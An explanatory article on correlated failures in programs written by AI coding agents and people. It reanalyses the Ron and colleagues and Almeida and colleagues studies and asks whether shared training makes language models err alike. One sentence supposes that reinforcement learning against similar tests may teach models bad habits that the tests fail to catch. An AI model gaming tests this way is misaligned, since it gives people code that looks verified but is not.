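Of the 21 attempts that failed, 12 never produced the required program, 5 produced one that crashed immediately, and only 4 gave a wrong answer. Python had the most successes, with 18 out of 23, followed by Rust with 17 and Pascal with 13. Derek Jones, who writes the blog Shape of Code, points out that the agents had no chance to repair a rejected program.

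As in 1986, the acceptance test was unlikely to catch rare failures. Many of the programs failed on 419 inputs in a million, and a program with that failure rate has a 92 per cent chance of passing.

### Which programs failed together

Ron and colleagues applied Knight and Leveson's statistical test and got z = 29.2, far above the threshold for rejecting independence. They then compared the programs in pairs by correlating their failure vectors, which list the inputs each program passed and failed. The correlation is 1 if two programs fail on exactly the same inputs and undefined if either never fails, so they could compare only the 21 faulty programs.

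These 21 programs form 210 pairs, and in 121 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. This happened even when the two programs were written in different languages (81 of 146 pairs) or by different agent systems (87 of 158 pairs, compared with 34 of 52 from the same system).

Twenty-one programs can produce 121 identical pairs only if sixteen share one set of failures, which gives 120 pairs, and two others share a different set, which gives one more. This and the other published counts are enough to reconstruct almost the whole pattern.

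| Programs | Failures of each | Where they fail |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0 | nowhere |
| 16 | 419 | the same 419 inputs |
| 1 | about 970 | those 419 inputs and about 550 others |
| 1 | 10,469 | those 419 inputs and 10,050 others |
| 2 | 10 | the same 10 inputs, all outside the 419 |
| 1 | about 435 | inputs on which no other program fails |

Eighteen of the 48 programs failed on each of the 419 inputs. Knight and Leveson's count does not reflect this, because it gives an input the same weight whether two programs fail on it or eighteen do. In their own experiment, no more than eight of the 27 programs failed on the same input.

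The ratio of 429 to 115 also makes the dependence look weaker than it was. The worst program failed so often that its chance overlaps with other programs account for about three-quarters of the expected 115. Without it, the expected number would drop to about 31, while the observed number would stay at 429.

This also explains an odd feature of the results for each language. Each language on its own had 419 coincident failures, almost as many as all three together, but far fewer expected ones. Jones repeated the calculation and reached the same conclusion with somewhat different numbers:

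| Language | Programs | Expected, Ron and colleagues | Observed, Ron and colleagues | Expected, Shape of Code | Observed, Shape of Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 13 | 2.7 | 419 | 6 | 426 |
| Python | 18 | 24.0 | 419 | 57 | 424 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.9 | 419 | 6 | 424 |

### The wrong circle

The fault behind the 419 shared failures affects two of the 15 launch interceptor conditions. The ninth is true if at least one group of three points, separated by fixed numbers of other points, cannot fit inside a circle of a given radius. The fourteenth is true if one such group does not fit inside a first circle and one fits inside a second. To decide whether three points fit, a program needs the radius of the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the agents' programs instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points.

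The two circles are the same if the points form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees. In a flatter triangle, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle is larger. Take the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1). The sides of the triangle are 10, √26 and √26, and its area is 5. The circumradius is the product of the sides divided by four times the area:

(10 × √26 × √26) / (4 × 5) = 260 / 20 = 13.

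But a circle of radius 5 centred on (5,0) contains all three points. The first two lie on its edge, and the third is only 1 from the centre. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a program that compares 6 with the circumcircle's radius of 13 reports that they don't.

One of the faulty programs, written in Pascal by Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, first checks that no two points are further apart than the diameter of the given circle. The points here pass that check, because the longest side is 10 and the diameter is 12. The program then uses the circumcircle and gets the wrong answer.

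The fault caused only 419 failures in a million, even though flat triangles are common among random points. It matters only when the given radius lies between the radii of the two circles. Even then, the ninth condition is true if any one group of points does not fit, so another group can make the final answer right by accident. The second condition applies the same test to consecutive points, which usually form more groups. This may be why the mistake showed up mainly in the ninth and fourteenth conditions.

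In their abstract, Ron and colleagues attribute many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that are "particularly hard or ambiguous". Their analysis of the faults supports "hard" but not "ambiguous" for the circle conditions, because whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius has only one correct answer, and the programs used the wrong geometry to compute it. Knight and Leveson had likewise attributed one of the mistakes their students shared to geometry rather than to the specification.

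Ron and colleagues found an ambiguity in the third and tenth conditions, which test whether an angle differs from a straight line by more than a given amount, ε. A program can measure the angle on one side and check whether it is smaller than π − ε, or measure it on the other side and check whether it is larger than π + ε. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can give different results with the supplied comparison function, which treats two numbers as equal if they are close enough and allows a larger gap for larger numbers.

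Suppose that the function ignores differences below one part in a million, that ε is 3, and that three points form an angle of 0.141589 radians. The first method compares the angle with π − 3, or 0.141593. They differ by about 26 parts in a million, so the condition is true. The second method compares 6.141596 with 6.141593. The absolute difference is the same, but it is only 0.6 parts in a million of these larger numbers, so the function treats them as equal and the condition is false. Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's programs used the second method, while the oracle used the first. The specification permits both, so counting these disagreements as failures favours the oracle's reading.

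The other faults were less common. One program used a wrong formula for the circumradius in the second condition. Another measured the distance from a point to a line segment in the seventh condition, when it should have used the infinite line through that segment. Some programs did not check whether a condition applied.

In *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (Shape of Code, 2026), Jones asks whether the programs' failures would still be correlated after someone fixed the most common mistakes. He notes that Nagel and Skrivan, in an earlier study of the same problem, traced about 80 per cent of wrong outputs to one mistake and 16 per cent to a second. Other mistakes caused failures once those two were fixed.

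In the reconstructed pattern, fixing only the circle fault would leave sixteen more of the agents' programs with no known failures. Ten coincident failures would remain, about as many as expected under independence. However, all ten would come from the two programs that fail on exactly the same inputs, and those two would almost never fail together by chance. A test of the total alone would miss this dependence.

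### What voting achieved

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible three-version units from the 48 programs. The average single program failed 387 times per million inputs, and the average unit 131 times. In testing, 11,844 of the units (68 per cent) never failed, compared with 56 per cent of the single programs. If the programs had kept their individual failure rates but failed independently, the average unit would have failed less than once per million inputs.

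Most of the perfect units would have been perfect however the faulty programs behaved, because two failure-free programs always outvote the third. There are 10,296 such units, 2,925 with three failure-free members and 7,371 with two. Of the other 7,000 units, only 1,548 never failed, because their members' failures did not overlap. Each of these 1,548 contains at least one of the three faulty programs that did not have the circle fault.

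The remaining 5,452 units failed in one of two ways. In 5,406 of them, at least two members had the circle fault, so the unit failed on all 419 inputs. The other 46 contained both of the programs that fail on the same ten inputs. The published average follows from these numbers:

(5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10) / 17,296 ≈ 131.

Voting therefore worked very well against faults that only one program had. It removed the 10,050 failures unique to the worst program, and no unit failed more than 419 times. It helped much less with the circle fault. A single program drawn at random from the 48 has a 37.5 per cent chance of failing on the 419 inputs. The chance is 31 per cent for a unit of three and would be 27 per cent for a unit of five. Adding versions reduces the chance only slowly because so many of the programs, though fewer than half, make the same mistake.

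The threefold improvement in the average also depends heavily on the worst program. Without that program, the average single program would fail 173 times in a million and the average unit 123 times, only a 1.4-fold improvement. Littlewood and colleagues had seen a similar but smaller effect when they removed the worst program from Knight and Leveson's collection.

Nogueira and colleagues propose separating the benefit of voting from the quality of the programs by measuring the fraction of the gain expected under independence that voting achieves. They count a unit as correct only if its majority passes every test. By this standard, voting raised the proportion of correct systems from 56 to 68 per cent. If failures had been independent, the proportion would have risen to about 89 per cent, so voting achieved a little over a third of the expected gain.

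A system that can stop safely can run two of these programs instead of three and fail less often. Of the 1,128 pairs that the 48 programs can form, 974 never fail together. The average pair fails together on about 57 inputs in a million, fewer than half as many as the average three-version unit. The drawback, as with the railway signals in Gothenburg, is that the system stops whenever the two programs disagree.

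Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful, and that their result confirms Hatton's argument that several versions are better than one good one. The first conclusion is reasonable, since voting reduced failures and the extra programs were cheap. The second goes further than the experiment supports, because Hatton's comparison assumed equal total effort, and none of the 48 programs received as much effort as three programs would, for example through more testing or a second agent's review. One test with an obtuse triangle might have exposed the circle fault in all 18 programs that had it.

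### Other inputs and other data

Jones also reran four of the agents' programs on five new sets of a million inputs, using the same generator with different random seeds.

| Program | Failures, original seed | Failures, five other seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5, Rust | 421 | 374 to 452 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex, Pascal | 421 | 372 to 451 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Pascal | 1,222 | 1,207 to 1,282 |
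| Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Python | 10,052 | 9,944 to 10,181 |

The results were stable. A count of around 420 should vary by about 20 by chance alone, so the range in the first two rows is only a little wider than expected. Those two programs failed equally often on the million inputs from the original seed, but their counts differed by one or two with four of the five new seeds, so their faults are not quite the same.

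Changing the input distribution mattered much more. The original generator drew each coordinate evenly from −100 to 100. In Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026), Jones made some values more likely than others, which brought the points closer together. When the average distance between two points fell from 104 to 73, the failure rate rose by a factor of 3.9. The failure rate fell in the one Python program he tested, so the effect depends on the fault. Real radar echoes would probably be less evenly spread than the generator's points, so failure rates in service could differ considerably.

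The inputs also differed from those of 1986, which may have favoured the agents. Knight and Leveson's test program rounded its coordinates, which often put points exactly in line, an awkward case for the students' programs. The part of the 2026 generator that Shape of Code reproduces does no rounding. Unless a later step rounds the coordinates, three random points would almost never lie exactly in line, so the million inputs would barely have tested that case. Comparing the agents' failure rates directly with the students' is therefore risky.

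Jones's figures don't match the published ones. Ron and colleagues report 48 accepted programs and no failures in Codex's programs. Jones, who obtained data from Ron, refers to 56 programs in one place and 59 in another, and two of the four he reran are faulty programs from Codex. He counts 14 programs with 421 failures each, whereas the published results imply 16 with 419 each. He evidently used a different edition of the dataset, though it is unclear whether that edition replaces the published one. Both editions show a large group of programs with the same number of failures. But Codex's apparently perfect record appears only in the published edition, so it is weak evidence that Codex writes more reliable programs than the other systems.

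### How far the result extends

The experiment covers one problem, and one fault dominates its results. A different specification, without a question about circles, might have produced far fewer shared failures or a different shared mistake. Ron and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may not apply to other kinds of software, such as long-running services that must track their state.

Each combination of agent, model and language also produced only one program. A language model's output is partly random, so a second attempt with the same combination might have avoided the circle fault, or introduced it. The experiment cannot show whether particular models nearly always produce this fault or whether most models produce it some of the time. In the first case, replacing a few models would remove most of the shared failures, but in the second, any new program might contain the fault.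 Generating several programs with each combination would distinguish the two cases.

The launch interceptor specification has also been public for decades, so the models may have seen it during training, along with programs or discussions based on it. This could have made the agents' programs more reliable than they would be on a new problem, and could also have given several models the same faulty solution. The experiment has no comparison with an unpublished specification that would reveal either effect.

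No one appears to have repeated the experiment with models released since June 2026. In July, Nogueira and colleagues and Almeida and colleagues published studies of shared failures in programs written for other problems. These studies can test whether the dependence is more general, but not whether newer models still choose the wrong circle.

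## Do AI-written programs fail together more than human-written ones?

No study has yet settled whether AI-written programs fail together more than human-written ones. Comparing the 1986 experiment with its repetition using coding agents can favor either group, depending on how one counts. Almeida and colleagues compared the two groups more directly in July 2026, using programs by people and models for the same three contest problems. Pairs of model-written programs did far better on one problem, and results on the other two were mixed.

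### Counting coincident failures

Knight and Leveson's students wrote programs that had about ten times as many coincident failures as expected if the programs failed independently (1,255 against 127). The agents' programs had a lower ratio than the students' when all languages were pooled, at 3.7 (429 against 115), but a higher one when Ron and colleagues took each language separately (17.5 for Python, 85 for Rust and 155 for Pascal). The agents' programs are the same in both analyses, so the differences must come from how the ratio works.

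The observed count is almost the same for one language (419) as for all three (429), because each language had at least two programs with the circle fault. By contrast, when failure rates are low, the expected count is roughly the number of inputs multiplied by the sum of pᵢpⱼ over all pairs of programs, so it grows roughly with the square of the number of programs and with the square of their failure rates.

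Suppose every program in a pool has the same fault and fails on the same 400 inputs in a million. If failures were independent, we would expect about 7 coincident failures with 10 programs, so the ratio of actual to expected coincident failures is 56. With 40 programs we would expect about 123, and the ratio falls to 3, even though the programs in both pools always fail together. A single bad program can also lower the ratio. Without the agents' worst program, the ratio for the whole pool would be about 14, higher than the students'.

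One could count pairs of programs that fail on the same input instead of counting inputs, so that an input on which 18 programs fail would count 153 times. By this measure, the students' programs failed together about 4,550 times, 36 times the number expected, and the agents' programs about 64,000 times, 550 times the number expected. The agents now look much worse, which agrees with the results of voting, where the students' programs had a 19-fold improvement and the agents' a threefold one.

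This doesn't show that models are worse than people either, because nearly all of the 64,000 come from the circle fault and the two experiments used different inputs.

### The same problems for people and models

Almeida and colleagues took three problems, and human-written programs that attempt them, from the UVa Online Judge, the contest website that van der Meulen had used. One problem was 3n+1. The other two involve factorials, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. In "Factovisors", a program must decide whether a given number divides n!, and in "Factors and Factorials", it must count how many times each prime number occurs in the factorisation of n!. They tested programs for 3n+1 and "Factovisors" on 5,000 inputs each, and programs for "Factors and Factorials" on all 99 inputs that its specification allows.

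The researchers kept each programmer's first valid program in each language, which gave them 15,295 human programs for 3n+1, 935 for Factovisors and 2,840 for Factors and Factorials. They then gave the same specifications to 14 language models, including five commercial models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and nine with openly available weights. Each model wrote programs in C, C++, Java and Pascal, at five temperature settings where possible. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. The researchers requested 100 programs for every combination of model, language and temperature, or 24,800 per problem, and discarded those that failed every test.

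Like van der Meulen, the researchers studied 1-out-of-2 systems and gradually removed the least reliable programs from each pool, so that they could compare human-written and AI-written programs at the same average failure rate. They measured the improvement from pairing as the average failure probability of a single program divided by that of a pair.

| Problem | Failure rate of a single program | Improvement, human pairs | Improvement, model pairs | Improvement if independent |
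|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 10,000 |
| 3n+1 | 1 in 10 million | about 1,900 | about 11,500 | 10 million |
| Factors and Factorials | 1 in 100,000 | 2,093 | 1,206 | 100,000 |
| Factovisors | 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 100,000 |
| Factovisors | 1 in 1 million | 330 | 657 | 1 million |

Model pairs had a large advantage over human pairs on 3n+1. On Factors and Factorials, model pairs did better when single programs failed between once in 100 and once in 10,000 inputs, but human pairs did better when the programs were more reliable. On Factovisors, human pairs did better at one failure in 100,000 inputs, and model pairs did better at one in a million. Almeida and colleagues conclude that model-written programs share failures, but tend to do so less than human-written ones, particularly on 3n+1 and Factovisors.

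### What the largest improvements measure

A program that fails any of 5,000 tests has a failure rate of at least 1 in 5,000, so a pool of programs can average 1 failure in 10 million only if at least 1,999 of every 2,000 pass every test. Almeida and colleagues warn that these perfect programs dilute the average, and that when few faulty programs remain, a single type of fault can inflate the result.

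The effect is easiest to see in a pool of N programs of which only one is faulty. Let that program fail on a fraction f of inputs. An average program then fails with probability f/N. If someone draws two programs at random, and may draw the same one twice, both fail with probability f/N². The improvement is

(f/N) / (f/N²) = N,

which is simply the number of programs in the pool. The study's published pool sizes match several of its reported improvements almost exactly:

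| Pool | Perfect programs | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Factors and Factorials, people, all languages | 2,091 | 2,093 |
| Factors and Factorials, models, all languages | 1,205 | 1,206 |
| Factors and Factorials, people, C | 896 | 897 |
| Factors and Factorials, models, C | 383 | 384 |
| 3n+1, models, C++ | 3,848 | 3,850 |
| 3n+1, models, all languages | 11,503 | about 11,500 |

The human-written programs' lead on Factors and Factorials comes from a pool with more perfect programs and one or two faulty ones. It is almost no evidence about whether people's mistakes overlap less than models' mistakes. Requesting more programs from the models might have reversed the lead.

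A few faulty programs can decide a comparison. Among the C++ programs for 3n+1, the models' lead at about one failure in 10 million apparently depends on four faulty programs out of more than 6,000. The improvement at that level was 3,850 for models and 1,427 for people. The models' figure is what 3,848 perfect programs and two faulty ones would give if the two failed on different inputs. The human figure is what 2,853 perfect programs and two faulty ones would give if the two failed on the same input.

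The comparison on 3n+1 at one failure in 10,000 is more informative. Model pairs did 20 times better, but the models had less than 1.5 times as many perfect programs as the people, so the size of the pools can't explain the gap. This is the study's best evidence that model-written programs can share fewer failures than human-written ones, though it comes from a single short and very well-known problem.

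### Which inputs were hard

Almeida and colleagues also counted how many programs failed on each input before filtering the programs by reliability. In the 3n+1 problem, 3,725 of the 5,000 inputs were hard for people, whose programs failed on them about 43 per cent of the time. Programs from openly available models also failed often on these inputs, while those from commercial models failed only about 2.5 per cent of the time.

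Most of this is probably due to a single mistake, which is failing to swap the two input numbers when the first is larger. Van der Meulen found that 26 per cent of the programs in his collection made this mistake and returned zero. The first number is larger in 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs.

A program with this fault fails about three-quarters of the tests, so the researchers' filter removes it long before the average failure rate falls to 1 in 10,000. The matched comparison therefore leaves out the most common human mistake. The commercial models' training data may also have included this trap. Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that specifications, programs and discussions of such contest problems have been online for years and may be in that data.

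Factors and Factorials gave the opposite result. Programs from commercial models failed more than 20 per cent of the time on 98 of the 99 inputs, those from the other models on all 99, and those written by people on only four. More than 90 per cent of the programs from Gemini 2.5 Pro passed some tests and failed others. Almeida and colleagues suggest that many programs may have calculated the answer correctly but not printed it in the exact layout the tests required.

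If so, many of the shared failures on this problem are weak evidence about how models reason about factorials, and an engineer could remove them by giving every version the same output routine. The human programmers also had some help with the layout, because the contest website tells authors when an answer is correct but badly presented and lets them try again. The study kept each author's first program that passed at least one test, so an author whose first attempt failed every test could enter the pool with a later one. The models' programs in the main analysis were first attempts. Almeida and colleagues also asked models to correct their programs, and report that this repaired some partial failures but did not change the overall pattern.

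On Factovisors, the failures were more spread out. Most inputs were of medium difficulty for people and easy for commercial models, and nearly all were hard for the openly available models. Results for the models as a group therefore depend on which models the researchers chose and how many programs each wrote. The nine openly available models wrote almost three-quarters of the programs requested. A pair of AI-written programs can also come from the same model, whereas two human programs in one language always come from different accounts.

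### Mixing languages

Pairing programs written in different languages sometimes improved reliability a great deal. For 3n+1, at a failure rate of one in 20,000, a C++ program and a Java program written by models were together 44,378 times as reliable as a single program. If the programs failed independently, a pair would be 20,000 times as reliable, so these pairs failed together less than half as often as independent programs would. At the same failure rate, pairs drawn from all the model-written programs were 4,790 times as reliable as a single program, and human-written pairs of C++ and Java programs were only 193 times as reliable.

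Results on the other problems were less clear. On Factovisors, at an average failure rate of one in 10,000, pairs of human-written C++ and Java programs showed an improvement of 817, against 349 for model-written pairs. But only 12 of the human Java programs were perfect, and a pool with that average failure rate could have held at most about two dozen programs. Many combinations with Pascal have no result for reliable programs, because the models wrote too few good Pascal programs. Almost two-thirds of their Pascal programs for 3n+1 were completely wrong or did not run.

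Almeida and colleagues infer that changing the language makes a model construct its algorithm differently. Their data cannot confirm this, because they recorded which tests each program failed but did not compare the algorithms. The agents' circle fault, which appeared in Pascal, Python and Rust, is a clear counterexample. Earlier work on human programs also found no general rule. van der Meulen found that mixing C, C++ and Pascal added little, although Pascal programmers made almost none of the loop mistakes that were common in C and C++. Popov, Stankovic and Strigini (2012), in *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'*, tried several ways of making human-written programs differ and found that the gains varied considerably between problems.

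### Changing the temperature

Raising the temperature made models' programs more varied but produced more unusable ones. On Factovisors, valid programs fell from 3,723 at the lowest temperature to 1,964 at the highest. Pairs of the remaining programs showed their largest improvement at the highest temperature, 4.73-fold on Factovisors and 3.51-fold on 3n+1. On Factors and Factorials the improvement stayed near 1.15-fold, as expected if most programs shared a formatting error.

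These figures are far smaller than the earlier ones because they include all valid programs, many of them poor. The researchers did not match the pools for reliability, so some of the gain at high temperatures may come from a change in how often individual programs fail. When they paired a model's program with a human one, the model's temperature did not affect the improvement.

### Pairing a person with a model

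Almeida and colleagues consider their most important finding to be that a human program and a model's program usually make a better pair than two programs from the same source. At a failure rate of one in 10,000 on the 3n+1 problem, mixed pairs improved reliability 6,342-fold, compared with 3,345 for model pairs and 168 for human pairs. At one in 100,000 on Factovisors, mixed pairs improved it 407-fold, compared with 119 for model pairs and 212 for human pairs. In some 3n+1 pools, mixed pairs did better than they would have if their failures were independent, so the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's model was negative.

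The study's way of counting pairs favours mixed pairs, because only a pair drawn from a single pool can contain the same program twice. This matters most in small pools. The human pool for Factovisors held roughly 560 programs at a failure rate of one in 100,000. An improvement factor of 212 implies that whenever a program failed, an average of 560/212, or about 2.64, programs failed on that input, including the program itself. Excluding that program leaves 1.64, so the improvement factor for two different human programs is about 559/1.64, or roughly 340. Mixed pairs would still be ahead, but by about a fifth instead of nearly a factor of two.

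For the 3n+1 problem, at a failure rate of one in 100,000, pairing a human-written program with one from the openly available models improved reliability by a factor of more than 2.9 million, 29 times what would be expected if the two failed independently. Almeida and colleagues call this figure deceptive. They attribute it to the poor quality of those models' programs, which means that the human program provides almost all of the pair's reliability.

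Comparing a pair of programs with the average of its members can overstate the benefit of the second program, so an engineer should compare the pair with its better member. Suppose one program fails on 10 inputs in a million and another on 100,000. They average about 50,000 failures, and the pair fails on at most 10, which is at least a 5,000-fold improvement. But if the second program also fails on those 10 inputs, the pair is no better than the first program alone.

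But this explanation does not fit the study's rule that the two pools in a mixed comparison must have the same average failure rate. The number of programs suggests another explanation. With pools of this size, an improvement in the millions is roughly what would result if one human program and one model's program had failed together on a single input, and a second shared failure would have halved the improvement.

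Mixed pairs with commercial models look more useful. On Factovisors, at one failure in 100,000, their improvement was 1,251, compared with 167 for pairs that used the openly available models. This fits the finding that people and commercial models had trouble with different inputs. It is unknown whether the result would hold for a new problem or for programmers who use AI themselves. The human programs in the study were written before such assistance was common.

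### What a fair test would need

A fair test would give people and models the same specifications, which no model could have seen in training. Both groups would also get the same examples, feedback on errors and number of attempts. The test would need more than one specification, because the results on the three contest problems differ so much.

The human programmers in the test should be professionals working today. Most of Knight and Leveson's students had only a few months' work experience, and the average contributor to the Online Judge was about 22 years old. Derek Jones of Shape of Code points out that later studies of human programmers found much lower error rates than the 1986 experiment, and suggests that this was because the experiment used students. Inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because undergraduates also wrote the Hong Kong programs of 2002, which were very reliable.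 Many professionals now write code with AI assistance, so the test would need one group that works without it and another that works as usual.

The researchers would then have to compare programs of similar reliability while keeping enough faulty ones to see whether their failures overlap. They would need many more than 5,000 test inputs, so that rare faults show up even in reliable programs, and they would have to count the different programs and faults behind each result. Each pair should contain two different programs, and models should not contribute hundreds of programs each if every person contributes one.

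It is easier to get such programs from models than from people. Van der Meulen once published a new problem on the Online Judge and received several hundred programs within half a year. A researcher who tried this now would get some programs written by models, and would need to supervise the programmers to know which ones.

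## Does shared training make language models err alike?

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, but no one has shown how much of this comes from shared training. Nearly all the evidence is correlational, because researchers have compared finished models that differ in many ways at once. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on small models, though it tested refusals rather than code. Two models trained separately on the same data behaved only slightly more alike than two models trained on different data.

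### Possible causes

Hard inputs make even unrelated programs fail together, so shared errors alone are not evidence of shared training. To show that training is responsible, a researcher has to change the training, keep the problem the same and see whether the errors change.

The most obvious possible cause of shared errors is overlapping training text. Developers train models on huge collections of web pages and code, and if many pages contain the same faulty formula, several models may learn it. The coding agents' circle fault could have arisen this way, or because the geometry is tricky. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models with and without the faulty pages. If the tricky geometry is the cause, removing the pages will make no difference.

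A model can also learn from another model's output, which is called distillation. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) explains that this requires only the first model's text, so a developer can do it with a competitor's product. It can also happen indirectly. According to *Tracing the Roots* (2026), developers mostly make datasets for the later stages of training by reworking existing ones, which creates hidden overlaps. If distillation causes shared errors, models that learned from one teacher should repeat its arbitrary mistakes, such as a particular wrong constant, while models with a different teacher should not. The difficulty of a task, by contrast, would affect both groups equally.

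A third possible cause of shared errors is similar reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, developers reward a model for completing tasks, which in programming often means passing tests. If several companies use similar tests, their models may learn the same bad habits that those tests fail to catch. Researchers could check this by comparing models before and after this stage. If similar tests are the cause, shared errors should increase mainly on the kinds of input that the tests omit, and models trained with different tests should become less alike. Task difficulty would not produce this pattern. None of the studies below isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

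Programs may also fail together because they use the same libraries or follow the same documentation. Human programmers share these sources too, so a comparison with people can't rule out this cause. A better check is to require a different library. If the shared error disappears without retraining, the original library or its manual was probably responsible. Supplying a corrected manual is a weaker check, because it may also make the programming task easier.

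### How often two wrong models agree

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. This prevents accurate models from seeming similar just because both are usually right.

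| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random choice is a weak baseline for judging whether shared training makes models err alike, because test writers try to make the wrong options in multiple-choice questions tempting. A tempting option may attract models regardless of what text they learned from.

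Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find out which pairs agreed most. In the Hugging Face collection, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. In the Helm collection, it was 2.2 points higher for models from the same company. These are correlations, and models from one company usually share data, methods and ancestors, so the regression cannot show which of these matters. Models from different companies can also err alike. A model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

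More accurate models agreed more often. In the Helm collection, the regression predicts 74 per cent agreement when two models from different companies are both one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and 52 per cent when both are one standard deviation below. The corresponding figures for Hugging Face are about 45 and 39 per cent.

Mistakes in the answer key could produce the same trend. Suppose the key is wrong for 300 questions, and every model gives the true answer to all of them. Two weak models both miss another 1,500 questions and choose the same wrong option on half of those. They appear to share a wrong answer on 1,050 of 1,800 questions, or 58 per cent. Two strong models both miss only 300 other questions and also choose the same wrong option on half. They appear to share a wrong answer on 450 of 600, or 75 per cent, though their real mistakes are no more alike than the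 weak models' are.

Correlations between numerical errors can also mislead, because errors measured from the same outcome tend to correlate even when the forecasts are independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. But suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters choose probabilities at random and independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors will correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. A comparison by Kim and colleagues has a similar weakness. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and measured every model's error from the same human rating.

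*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models about 300 writing systems. The models departed from the overall frequency of each feature in much the same way, with an average correlation of 0.937. The study attributes this to shared training text, which is plausible because a model can hardly work out the features of an obscure script by reasoning. But a correlation between finished models can't confirm that explanation.

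### Measuring similarity beyond chance

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy with a measure that covers all questions, including those that only one model gets wrong:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer when each picks one at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is the chance that two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are 90 per cent accurate on questions with four options, expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1/3, or about 0.813. If their observed agreement is 90 per cent, κ is 0.087/0.187, or about 0.46.

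The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group that came from other developers. κ rose with accuracy on two sets of questions.

The formula for expected agreement treats every question as equally difficult, an assumption Knight and Leveson also kept, so differences in difficulty alone can make κ positive. To check for this, Goel and colleagues grouped the questions by how many models answered them correctly. Similarity was about the same in every group, but slightly higher for the hardest questions. This suggests that unequal difficulty does not fully explain the similarity, though some wrong options may still be more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key also raise κ, most of all for accurate models.

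Goel and colleagues also did what they call a preliminary analysis of the causes. They compared models before and after instruction tuning, further training on examples of requests and good responses. They also included a model built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design that most language models use. The table gives κ for some of the pairs.

| Pair | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
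|---|---|---|
| Falcon transformer and Falcon Mamba | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama transformer | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama transformer | 0.02 | 0.07 |

All three pairs were more alike after instruction tuning, and Goel and colleagues suggest that similar tuning data may be the reason. They also suggest that architecture matters less than training. The first column fits this, but in the second, two transformers from different companies are more alike than the two Falcon models, which have different architectures. With so few models, either pattern could be due to chance.

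Confidence also affects κ. Suppose two models always favour the same answer to two-choice questions and are right 70 per cent of the time. If both are certain of every answer, κ is 1, but if both give their favoured answer a probability of 60 per cent, κ is 0.03. Instruction tuning could therefore raise κ by making models more confident. Goel and colleagues also found the trend with accuracy under other measures, so confidence can't fully explain it, but the table uses only κ.

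### Invented packages

Invented package names are better evidence of whether models err alike than multiple-choice answers, because there is no short list of wrong options. A package is a bundle of code that programmers install by name from a public registry. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can then publish malware under those names.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming prompts to five models from four companies and checked the packages they mentioned against the registries. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the mentions were of invented packages. The models invented 2,282 names in total, including 104 that all five invented. These 104 are less than 5 per cent of the names but account for 42 per cent of the mentions of invented packages (2,699 of 6,363).

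Most invented names were less widely shared. On average, two models shared 22 per cent of all the names that either had invented. In the 2024 study that Churilov repeated, which tested 16 models, 81 per cent of the invented names each came from only one model. These figures don't measure the rate of coincident failure, since two models may have invented the same name in response to different prompts.

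Models from the same company did not always overlap most. The overlap was 34 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini but 18 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from Anthropic. Churilov suggests that shared training data or similar naming habits could explain the high overlap, but says the study cannot distinguish the two.

Churilov offers two explanations for the 104 universal names. Tutorials may refer to a package by an informal name, which several models then learn, or the models may extend a naming convention too far. Four of the names, for example, belong to parts of the JavaScript framework Ember that are available only inside its main package. But 54 of the 104 are one character away from the name of a real package, so some may be easy to confuse with real names. Giving human programmers the same prompts, without letting them look names up, would show whether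 they make the same mistakes.

Some of the apparent errors were correct, an example of the answer-key problem. Python programs sometimes refer to a package by a different name from the one used to install it, and earlier versions of the study counted some of these references as inventions. Of the names on the earlier universal list, 26 came only from correct code.

### Recurring security flaws

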